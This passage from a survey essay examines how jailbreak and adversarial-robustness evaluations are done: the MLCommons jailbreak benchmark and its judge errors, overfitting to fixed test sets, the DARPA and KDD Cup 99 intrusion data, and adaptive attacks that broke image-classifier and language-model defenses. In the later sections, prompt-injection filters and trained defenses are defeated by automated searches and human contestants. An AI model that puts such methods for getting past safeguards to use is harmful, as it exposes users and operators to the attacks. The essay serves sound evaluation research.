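Researchers still use both benchmarks, though often only in part. *AdversariaLLM* includes their requests, and Beyer and colleagues recommend HarmBench's judge as one of two to report. But many people who invent new attacks still write their own test code. Beyer and colleagues say the shared frameworks are inflexible, sometimes unreliable and hard to learn, and that universities give little credit for maintaining them. HarmBench's code often failed to filter out prompts that no user could send. The field has therefore partly standardized the requests and the judges, but the steps between them still vary from paper to paper.

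### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an organization that develops shared AI benchmarks, has tried to standardize the whole pipeline. In its jailbreak benchmark, every model receives each harmful request twice or more: once in plain form and then again after a jailbreak has transformed it. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of acceptable answers without an attack − share of acceptable answers under attack

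The gap is the difference between a model's rates of unsafe answers with and without an attack, and it shows how much the attack changed the model's behaviour. Suppose two models both give unsafe answers to 20% of attacked requests, but without an attack one gives them to 2% of requests and the other to 19%. Their gaps are 18 points and one point, so the attack made a large difference only to the first model. Readers need both rates because the second model has the smaller gap but is no safer.

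Maple and colleagues began with about 12,000 public prompts from AILuminate, an existing MLCommons safety test, and tried them on 12 models. They kept prompts to which at least two models had responded unsafely, then chose those that most of the other models had handled safely. From these, two reviewers picked 24 for each of 11 hazards, or 264 in total. The team chose the models to test by number of downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. Eight open models completed the test. The judge could not handle one of the 12 attacks, so the results cover 11.

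The judge gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harmful act as acceptable and one for helping with it. For most hazards, a 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it counts as unsafe. The same standard applies with and without an attack, and MLCommons maintains it for its general safety test as well as for jailbreaks.

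These are the overall result and five of the eleven hazards:

| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

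The attacks had the largest effect for hazards where models usually refuse a plain request. But some of the baselines rest on very few answers. The 1.56% baseline for violent crimes is three unsafe answers out of 192, from eight models that each answered 24 plain requests. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while several types that disguise or slightly alter the request did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, hardly more than with no attack.

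The overall gap was 7.57 points, but the three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers with an attack than without one. The benchmark can't show whether they recognized the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the transformed requests, or gave answers that the judge misclassified.

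The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues validated it on 859 human-labelled answers. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

These error rates can't be right for the answers in the benchmark itself. If t is the true share of unsafe answers, a judge with these error rates would report on average

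0.836 × t + 0.379 × (1 − t)

This rate would be at least 37.9% even if every answer were safe, but the benchmark's overall rates are 11.08% and 18.65%, and the most successful type of attack reached only 35.7%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than the benchmark's, which may include many plain refusals. The validation therefore shows that the judge makes mistakes on hard cases, but we can't use it to estimate how far off the published rates are.

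Judging errors can distort the Resilience Gap because attacks often make answers harder to judge. If a model never gives an unsafe answer, but the judge wrongly flags 4% of its answers to plain requests and 12% of its answers to attacked requests, its reported gap would be 8 points, more than the benchmark's average. If the judge's error rates were the same in both conditions, its mistakes would instead shrink a real gap.

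Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but they consider the judge stable enough to grade models relative to a reference model. That seems optimistic, because the comparison removes only errors that affect both models equally, and they acknowledge that the errors may differ between models. The top grade also requires an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%, so a perfectly safe model could get it only if the judge wrongly flagged no more than one answer in a thousand.

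The first version, v0.5, released in October 2025, introduced the paired design and reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. Version 0.7, released in February 2026, was a classification of jailbreaks, not a new test. Version 1.0 added systematic ways of choosing requests and models, the two-part scoring and the comparison with human labels. It also changed the models, requests, attacks and judge, so the gap's fall from 19.8 to 7.57 points is not evidence that models have become safer. The smaller models' gap of 21 points is close to the v0.5 average.

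This is a serious limitation for cumulative research. RobustBench can compare a classifier from 2018 with one from 2024 because its maintainers ran the same attack on both. MLCommons could make the versions of its test comparable by running some of the old models through the new version, which would be worth doing each time the test changes.

MLCommons also keeps the transformed prompts, the attack code and the judge's components secret, so that developers can't train on them and attackers can't use them. Approved auditors can inspect the evidence, but most researchers can't repeat the test or run it on a defense they are developing. MLCommons plans to offer the benchmark as a service, which would let more people use it while keeping the attacks secret.

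### Whether jailbreak resistance can be standardized

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe many of the same problems as Beyer and colleagues but are more pessimistic. Both papers appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, where Rando and colleagues used the blunter title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They warn that another decade of work may produce little of value, because researchers now study problems they can't define, solve or evaluate properly.

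They argue that harm has no formal definition. A benchmark can still adopt one, just as image researchers adopted the limit of 8/255. The reviewers' agreement on the first 40 MLCommons answers suggests that people can apply such a definition fairly consistently, although agreement on the two component scores was lower, at 0.54 and 0.63. The results show how often models violate the adopted definition, which is enough to compare them, though people who define harm differently may not care about the ranking.

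Rando and colleagues also point out that hosted models change without notice. Even the MLCommons test lost two of its ten chosen models when the company hosting them changed its service. Testing only open models mostly avoids this problem but leaves out many of the most widely used systems. Private tests have the same problem, so it is a reason to use open models and record versions whether or not a test is standardized.

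A third argument is that a benchmark can overstate how well a defense works if the defense contains the benchmark's judge. Suppose attacks get harmful answers from a model half the time, and the judge flags 80% of those answers. If the developer runs the same judge on every answer and replaces the flagged ones with refusals, the measured ASR falls to zero, while the true rate falls from 50% to 10%. A public standard judge makes this easier to do, even by accident, because developers may use it simply as the best judge available. Testers can avoid this by using a second judge that the developer didn't have, or by reading a sample of the answers.

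A much harder problem is that there is no natural limit on what a jailbreak may contain. Without one, a standard attack has no definite value to bound, whereas AutoAttack has one for image classifiers. Some texts are clearly uninteresting, such as a request to repeat harmful material the user supplied, but nobody has a general rule for excluding them. Rando and colleagues add that people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do, so a standard attack program is probably much further from the worst case than AutoAttack is. Fixing the number of queries or the amount of computation makes attacks easier to compare, but it doesn't show what a clever person could achieve with the same budget.

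Most of these facts are arguments for a better standard, but the last one limits what any standard can show. A common pipeline can pair the requests and remove the 14-point differences that come from templates and stored parameters, but a low ASR would still not be evidence that no jailbreak works.

Differences between pipelines matter less when the claimed effect is large. Beyer and colleagues concede that small, noisy tests are good enough in such cases, and they cite adaptive attacks that reached very high success rates on only 50 requests. An attack that breaks a supposedly secure defense on nearly every request refutes the claim of security, whichever chat template the attacker used. But to show that a new defense lowers the attack success rate from 50% to 40%, researchers need to test both defenses with the same requests, settings and judge.

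Rando and colleagues don't reject shared problems either. They think researchers can show a real danger without defining harm precisely, but should study narrow, formally defined problems if they want scientific understanding. Schwinn and colleagues propose something similar. Prompt injection partly meets this requirement, because a program can check whether a model sent an e-mail it shouldn't have. But the attacker can still write almost anything, and realistic test environments are hard to build.

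## Evidence on overfitting to fixed tests and on outdated attacks

A fixed test can become less informative as people use it. Models tuned repeatedly on the same test images may do worse on other images. Researchers who compare designs using only one attack may pick designs that the attack happens to be weak against. If the test replays stored attacks, developers can train their models to withstand exactly those attacks. All three are Goodhart effects, but some do much more damage than others.

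### Tuning to the test images

Suppose a contest organizer scores submissions on 4,000 hidden labels, and one participant submits 1,000 times. If she wrote all her submissions in advance, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that every score is within 3.7 percentage points of the true one. The guarantee fails if she can use earlier scores to design later submissions.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how badly a leaderboard on a fixed test can fail. In its example, a participant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses for a task with two possible labels. Each list scores about 50%, some slightly more by luck. She keeps the lists that scored at least 50% and combines them by taking a majority vote on each label. By a rough calculation, the combined list would score about 61% on the leaderboard but be right only half the time on new data.

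Under their remedy, the Ladder, the organizer announces a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. Since scores can't rise above 100%, only a limited number of improvements can be that large, and the participant learns very little from her other submissions.

| Leaderboard | Error after k submissions on n labels |
|---|---|
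| Announces every score | Can reach the order of √(k/n) |
| Ladder | At most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) |
| Any possible method | At least of the order of √(log k/n) in the worst case |

These bounds leave out constant factors, but they show how the error grows with the number of submissions. When submissions rise from ten to a thousand, the possible error of an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while the Ladder's bound, with 4,000 labels, grows by about 13%.

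In practice, people rarely exploit a leaderboard this way. Blum and Hardt re-scored 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. Their explanation is that participants who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

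A test set is harder to protect when many researchers use it and read each other's papers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. Research groups that share what they learn from a benchmark may resemble one participant with many accounts. The Ladder also requires hidden labels, but CIFAR-10's labels are public, and anyone can run AutoAttack as often as they like.

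### What new test sets revealed

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much a decade of reusing the same test sets had led to overfitting in ordinary image classification. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures, including the labelling instructions, as closely as they could. They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from the same larger collection as the original test set, and 10,000 for ImageNet from the photo website Flickr, mostly from the same period as the originals.

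Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the part of the drop due to tuning on the old test images, and the distribution gap is the part that arises if the new images are harder. Sampling error was about one point, too small to explain the drops.

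If tuning were the main cause, later models should have lost more than earlier ones, because their designers had more old results to learn from. The opposite happened. On CIFAR-10, an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. The new accuracy closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. On ImageNet, it corresponded to about 1.1. The rankings hardly changed, and Recht and colleagues recovered the original ImageNet accuracies by using only the easiest new images. They conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning is an unlikely explanation for the lower accuracies. Their results don't rule out a small adaptivity gap, but a gap of about the same size in every model wouldn't affect the ranking.

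Defenders of benchmarks can fairly cite this as reassurance about reusing test data, but it is much weaker reassurance about reusing attacks. Ordinary accuracy is an average over images, so testing on new images from the same source is a good way to check it. Robust accuracy also depends on the worst permitted change to each image, and testing on new images doesn't establish whether the attack found that change.

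The earlier formula for a reported score can include both problems:

reported score = r + g + a

Here *r* is the defense's true robust accuracy on new images, *g* is the attack's shortfall, and *a* is the error from tuning to the test images. A hidden test set with a Ladder would keep *a* small, because the theory covers any score that marks each image as a success or a failure, and robust accuracy under the standard attack is such a score. It would not reduce *g*. A defense that scores 65% only because it spoils the attack's gradients will probably score about 65% on new images too, so a careful replication would confirm the wrong number.

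### Tuning to the attack

To test whether defenses are tuned to an attack, researchers have to keep the images the same and change the attack. Croce and Hein did roughly this with AutoAttack, and the ranking of defenses changed far more than rankings did when Recht and colleagues changed the images. Unequal effort in the original tests explains some of this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. It does show that a ranking can hold up on new images and still depend heavily on the attack.

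A group can tune to an attack without meaning to. It tries many variants of a defense and publishes the one with the highest score, which may have a high r, a high g or both. If r and g vary independently among the variants and follow normal distributions, the share of the winner's apparent gain that is real is on average

σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ_g²)

where σᵣ and σ_g are the standard deviations of r and g. If true robustness varies by one point and the shortfall by 0.1, about 99% of the gain is real. If the shortfall varies by three points, only 10% is real, and most of the group's work has gone into defeating the attack.

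Results from RobustBench fit this model fairly well. Harder testing barely lowered the scores of most ordinary adversarially trained networks, so choosing among them by their AutoAttack scores seems safe. But the apparent gain from *MeanSparse* disappeared under a tailored attack. Relying on AutoAttack scores seems riskiest when a defense adds an unusual component, which is also when a new idea is most likely to look like a breakthrough.

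### Stored attacks in intrusion detection

Stored attacks become outdated faster than a procedure that computes new inputs for each model, because developers can filter out the stored attacks or train on them. Computer security has long experience with this problem. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion-detection systems, which look for signs of attack in network traffic or a computer's logs, for DARPA. The laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base, mixed in attacks, and gave every research group the same recordings.

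The 1999 DARPA intrusion detection evaluation deliberately added attacks that the developers had not seen. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) reports results for the best system in each category of attack, allowing at most ten false alarms a day. On average, these systems detected 72% of undisguised attacks from the 1998 evaluation but only 19% of new ones. No system detected any instance of ten of the 58 attack types. If the test had reused only the 1998 attacks, the systems would have looked much better at detecting attacks than they were.

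Many systems compared traffic with the signatures of known attacks, and these signatures often missed even variants of old attacks. For instance, some rules detected an intruder who scanned a network quickly but not one who waited a minute between steps. Part of the gap arose because twelve of the new attacks targeted Windows NT, which the evaluation included for the first time. But the systems also missed many new attacks on the more familiar UNIX machines.

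McHugh (2000), in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, agreed that the systems were poor at detecting new attacks, though he thought the evaluators could have learned this with much less work. His main criticism was that nobody had shown that the artificial traffic caused false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless but odd data, including sudden floods of packets from badly written software, and the simulation apparently left this out. On the four days he checked, the simulated traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with 500 for a university building with about 100 workstations.

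The traffic rate matters because the evaluators counted false alarms per day. If false alarms rise in proportion to traffic, a detector that raises 10 a day at 50 kilobits per second would raise 100 a day at 500 kilobits per second. Lippmann and colleagues designed details of the 1999 traffic to give false-alarm rates like those of an existing Air Force detector, but they warned that the rates might not hold on real networks.

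A program could detect the attacks in these recordings by reading only each packet's time-to-live value, a counter that every router on the packet's route lowers by one. KDnuggets (2007), a data-mining newsletter, explains that all the malicious packets had values of 126 or 253, while almost all the harmless ones had 127 or 254. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, compared the recordings with real traffic from a university server and warned that such artifacts could help a system detect supposedly novel intrusions.

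### Twenty years of KDD Cup 99

The organizers of the 1999 KDD Cup contest turned the 1998 recordings into about five million training records, each describing one network connection with 41 features. These features don't include the time-to-live value, but *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009) reported that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates.

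They also trained seven standard kinds of classifier three times each. All 21 classifiers correctly labelled about 98% of the training records and 86% of the test records. This made the methods hard to tell apart, and repeated records could distort the ranking. A support vector machine scored only 65% on the original test, partly because it mislabelled a record that appeared very often. It was the only one of the seven methods to score higher on a new test set without duplicates.

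Tavallaee and colleagues note that papers on methods that look for abnormal traffic reported detection rates of 98% with 1% false alarms. Yet few commercial products used such methods, and practitioners considered them immature. High scores on the shared data were apparently no longer good evidence that a method would work in practice.

Their replacement dataset, NSL-KDD, has no duplicate records and a higher proportion of hard ones. They kept 585 of the 589 distinct test records that at most five of 21 classifiers had labelled correctly, but only 10,694 of the 64,468 that all 21 had labelled correctly. This made it easier to tell methods apart again, but the test was still outdated because its attacks dated from 1998.

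Researchers kept using the old data. KDnuggets attributed this to a "lack of anything better". In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) found that the 1999 recordings were still widely used despite their known faults. In *KDD Cup 99 Data Sets*, two decades after the contest, Siddique, Akhtar and colleagues (2019) were still concerned about how many recent studies relied on the contest's data.

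Sharing the data did not make results consistent. In *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set*, Engen, Vincent and Phalp point to conflicting findings in the literature. One likely reason is that groups used different test sets. According to Tavallaee and colleagues, many tested on random parts of the training data, while others used the official test data.

The field also benefited from these tests. McHugh reports that several researchers attributed much of their progress to the DARPA evaluations, especially the shared recordings, but others told him they had spent a third to a half of their effort on evaluation tasks that brought them little or no benefit. Engen and colleagues credit the KDD Cup with showing that machine learning could be useful for intrusion detection. In 1999, the DARPA evaluators also asked each group to explain its missed attacks and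 false alarms, and McHugh thought these explanations were probably much more useful than the scores.

Public release also let outsiders find flaws in the recordings, including the artifacts that Mahoney and Chan discovered. The field was much better at criticizing the test than at replacing it. Lincoln Laboratory developed a more flexible testbed, LARIAT, which Haines, Rossey and Lippmann describe in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, but researchers kept using the old files. A stored dataset is easy to download and gives results that look comparable with earlier papers, so individual groups have little reason to abandon it.

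### Aging jailbreak sets

Public jailbreak files are more like the DARPA recordings than like AutoAttack. The evidence that they are becoming less able to distinguish between models is still mostly indirect, but there are good reasons to expect this.

Jailbreaks depend on chance differences in training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 25 different mixtures of data. For each mixture, they ran the initial training three times with different random seeds, then gave each result the same safety training twice. This produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from every model to each jailbreak prompt and compared how often the models failed to refuse.

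| What differed between two models | Average correlation of non-refusal rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| Only the seed of the safety training | 0.984 |
| The seed of the initial training | 0.811 |
| The data mixture | 0.779 |

Changing only the random seed of the initial training therefore mattered almost as much as changing the data. In 98% of cases, a model's responses to 50 random prompts were enough to identify which of 75 initial training runs it came from.

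So a file of jailbreaks collected from one model will usually work less well on the next, even if nobody has made the next one safer. Suppose a prompt's non-refusal rate is two standard deviations above average on one model. With a correlation of 0.811, its expected rate on a model from another seed is only about 1.6 standard deviations above average. A developer could mistake this drop for progress. The experiment used models with at most a billion parameters and counted refusals, not harmful answers, so the size of the effect may differ for commercial models. Two models can also fail on different prompts and still have the same overall non-refusal rate.

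Running an attack procedure afresh avoids much of this problem, but somebody still has to choose its settings. Maple and colleagues chose the settings for the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark by trying each attack on three models and keeping the versions that succeeded most often. They acknowledge that this could unfairly disadvantage those three models, and they plan for the next version to exclude models used in generating the attacks.

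They also note that some of their attacks are several years old and may have worked better on the models of that time. This could partly explain why the attacks had almost no average effect on the five larger models in their test. An attack that no longer changes models' behaviour can't show which of two models would better resist a new one. But the result could also mean that the larger models are robust, and only tests with newer attacks could show which explanation is right.

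Contamination is another reason to expect fixed tests to become less reliable over time. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) uses 250 harmful requests from AdvBench as safety-training data. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tests models on 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from HarmBench, along with Somali translations. A model trained on AdvBench could therefore be tested on some of its training requests in what appears to be a new benchmark.

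Careful researchers check for overlap between training and test data, but they mostly look for copies of the same text. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* found no AdvBench training request that also appeared in HarmBench, but it found related aims and does not claim that the two sets are fully independent. *HARC* (2026), which proposes another defense, reports that one of its training sets shares topics but no exact prompts with its attack tests. Some overlap in topic is unavoidable because developers want models to refuse the kinds of dangerous requests that the tests contain. It becomes a problem when a model learns a benchmark's typical wording and the score no longer predicts how the model handles other wordings.

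The method of Recht and colleagues would work well here. Researchers could write new harmful requests by the same procedure as AdvBench or HarmBench and compare attack success rates on the old and new sets. If recent models did much better on the old requests than on the new ones, while older models did about equally well on both, contamination would be a likely cause. To also detect training against particular jailbreaks, researchers would have to replace the jailbreaks too.

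## Evidence from attackers who adapt to the defense

Computer-security researchers test a defense by having someone study it and then try to break it. Between 2018 and 2025, four groups of specialists did this for 43 published defenses, one at a time, and found that 41 were less robust than claimed. Twelve of the 43 defenses were for language models, and nearly all the rest were for image classifiers.

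### Defenses that hide gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proof. Seven of the defenses scored well because they had spoiled, or "obfuscated," gradients. They rounded pixel values, made random choices, or ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

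Athalye and his coauthors estimated a usable gradient in other ways and kept to the threat model that each paper had chosen. Six of the seven defenses failed completely and the other one partly. These are some of the results:

| Defense | Data | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoding each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
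| The same recoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches and similar transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Some of the original papers contained warning signs. The recoding defense kept 80% accuracy under its developers' own white-box attack but only 67% on reused images that had fooled a different network, so the white-box attack must have been too weak. The researchers who resized images at random had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

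The two defenses whose claims held up both used adversarial training. The network by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and AutoAttack later lowered this only to 44.04%. So specialists had identified adversarial training, the approach behind all the later RobustBench records, two years before the field had a standard attack.

### Authors who tried to break their own defenses

Tramèr and colleagues report that hardly any authors tested their defenses against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. If the main problem had been a lack of adaptive testing, the newer defenses should have held up much better than they did.

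Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. Every defense was weaker than claimed. The table shows six of the results on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to about 8/255 unless otherwise noted.

| Defense | How it works | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
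|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Makes the output jump abruptly as the image changes | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each learn a different yes-or-no task | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity, at about 2.5/255 | Trains several networks to disagree about the less likely labels | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with other images before classifying it | About 57% | 43.9% |
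| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Drops pixels at random and reconstructs the image | About 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses a separately trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

Mixup inference raised the network's accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point, from 42.5%. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives the same type of network over 40%.

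According to the case notes, at least three of the thirteen papers had no explicit adaptive test, so "nearly all" is a slight overstatement. But many of the other authors had made a real effort. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, and wrote that its developers "seemed to have done everything right". The developers had designed an attack for the defense, but the attack's goal didn't quite match what a real attacker needed.

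The new attacks used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each of the thirteen papers. One team did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Defenses that act at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, evaluated nine defenses of a kind that RobustBench excludes. These defenses run an optimization on every input, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. The team included Croce and Hein, who had built AutoAttack, but instead of relying on it, they chose a suitable attack for each defense.

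| Group that proposed the defense | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Same network without the defense | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Chen (at 2/255) | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59 times |
| Wu | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Alfarra | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Shi | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Qian | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
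| Hwang | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Mao | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Yoon | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

(For the defense by Chen's group, Croce and colleagues list 34.5% as the reported accuracy, but that is the score of their own reconstruction. The original paper claimed 50%.)

The column for the undefended network is the most informative. Four of the defenses made a robust network slightly weaker, and one made no difference. Three others added between 3.7 and 5.6 points to networks with little or no robustness. Only the defense from Yoon's group added a lot, but it reached 33.7%, well below Madry's network, which uses a small fraction of the computation.

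A standard tool had contributed to some of the errors. AutoAttack is designed to attack a network directly, and it returns the original image when it fails to fool that network. Kang's group and Mao's group instead ran it on undefended networks and tested their defenses on the resulting images. The undefended networks were already fairly robust, so most of the images came back unaltered. On 1,000 images, Kang's defense scored 60.9% this way, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues also used altered images that had failed to fool the undefended network.

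Mao's group and Hwang's group had also run adaptive attacks, but these were no stronger than their non-adaptive ones. This should have made both groups suspicious, because an attacker who knows the defense can always use an attack that ignores it.

### Two readings of the image results

Supporters of adaptive testing say these failures prove that nothing can replace a tailored attack. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have broken all thirteen defenses, and Croce and colleagues found that the best attack varied by defense. Supporters of benchmarks can answer that most of these authors did try to attack their own defenses but failed to expose the weaknesses. They can argue that if authors' tailored tests are this unreliable, every defense should at least have to pass a standard test that its authors can't weaken.

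Both readings are right about some of the defenses. Ensemble diversity is a good example for the benchmark side. Its developers had run their main attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues began by changing nothing but the settings:

| Change to the attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
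| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different existing attack on the remaining images | 5%, then 0% after repeats |

None of this required insight into the defense. AutoAttack sets its own step size and runs longer, so it would probably have caught most of the error.

Results on a detector called "The Odds are Odd" support the other side. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues then designed an attack against this detector that fooled the classifier every time and was never detected. AutoAttack is designed only to produce a wrong label, not to evade a detector, so running it for longer would not have revealed the problem.

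The k-winners-take-all defense is an intermediate case. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.50%, enough to show that the claim of about 50% was badly wrong. But the tailored attack reduced the accuracy of a network of the same type to 0.16%, so someone who relied on AutoAttack would still have believed that the defense had some value.

Tramèr and colleagues' further conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong, since Yao and colleagues later wrote a program that assembled attacks from known parts and often beat AutoAttack. But such a program can only try the parts it has, so people still have to add new ones when a defense works in a new way.

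Both readings leave out who runs the test. Authors want their defense to survive, while the specialists wanted to break it and had a lot of practice at breaking defenses. Telling authors to run an adaptive attack changes neither their incentives nor their skill. A fixed attack leaves authors less freedom to test gently. An independent attacker leaves them even less, but there are few independent attackers. Carlini worked on three of the four papers discussed here, and Tramèr on two. The four papers together cover 43 defenses in almost eight years, whereas Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks for one paper.

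### Twelve language-model defenses

By 2025, researchers working on language models had largely gone back to weak tests. Nasr and colleagues considered these tests worse than the evaluations of image defenses a decade earlier, because they relied on stored prompts or generic attacks that nobody had adapted to the defense. For most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues examined, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

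For each defense, they chose the methods most likely to work. In one method, a language model proposed attacks and learned from its successes through reinforcement learning. In another, an evolutionary search repeatedly had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts. They also used an existing gradient-based attack on one defense and ran a public contest for human attackers. Unless noted otherwise, the table gives the share of test cases in which the automated attack succeeded.

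| Kind of defense | Defense | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more for each |
| Training on known kinds of attack | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for each |
| Training on known kinds of attack | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more for each |
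| Filters that look for attacks | PIGuard | 71% |
| Secrets hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| Secrets hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |

MetaSecAlign is a version of the open model Llama-3.3 70B trained to ignore prompt injections. Its developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office tasks and may encounter planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested the model on 80 AgentDojo cases. The benchmark's stored attack succeeded 5% of the time, close to the developers' figure, but their own search for attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

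The stored attack succeeded against the ordinary Llama model in 35% of cases, so MetaSecAlign appeared to have removed most of the danger. Under the search, MetaSecAlign only lowered the success rate from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37, which might discourage a casual attacker but not a determined one.

Knowing how the defense worked also helped the attack. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. On the Llama model, the search already succeeded in 76% of cases without details of this mechanism, and in 95% once Nasr and colleagues supplied them. The 19-point gap is the part of MELON's apparent robustness that depended on secrecy, which a defense shouldn't rely on under Kerckhoffs's principle.

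The twelve defenses Nasr and colleagues chose don't include systems such as CaMeL that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text. Against such systems, the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen cases, because planted text can't influence an existing plan. The researchers note that this design suits only some tasks and makes the model less useful. Still, the result is evidence against defenses that try to make a model recognize or ignore hostile text, and much weaker evidence against those that restrict what the text can affect.

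### Human attackers and automated search

More than 500 people competed in the contest for $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues could compare them with the search in 29 scenarios, each a particular task with a particular model and defense. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded.

This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the search beat the other two. A single run of the search was therefore roughly as good as a strong individual. The group did better partly because its many members had different ideas, and running the search several times might close some of the gap.

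The 100% figure is more relevant to whether a defense is safe to deploy, since a system on the internet faces many attackers and only one has to succeed. That result also means that a defense that survives the automated search may still fail against human attackers. Nasr and colleagues recommend using both kinds of attack and advise developers not to treat their automated attacks as a target to beat.

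### False confidence

Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". As with image classifiers, one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but an attack may fail simply because the attacker was unskilled, gave up early or had a bug in the code.

Surviving an attack can still be good evidence of robustness, depending on how often that attack breaks weak defenses. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that one new defense in ten is robust and that a robust defense passes every test.

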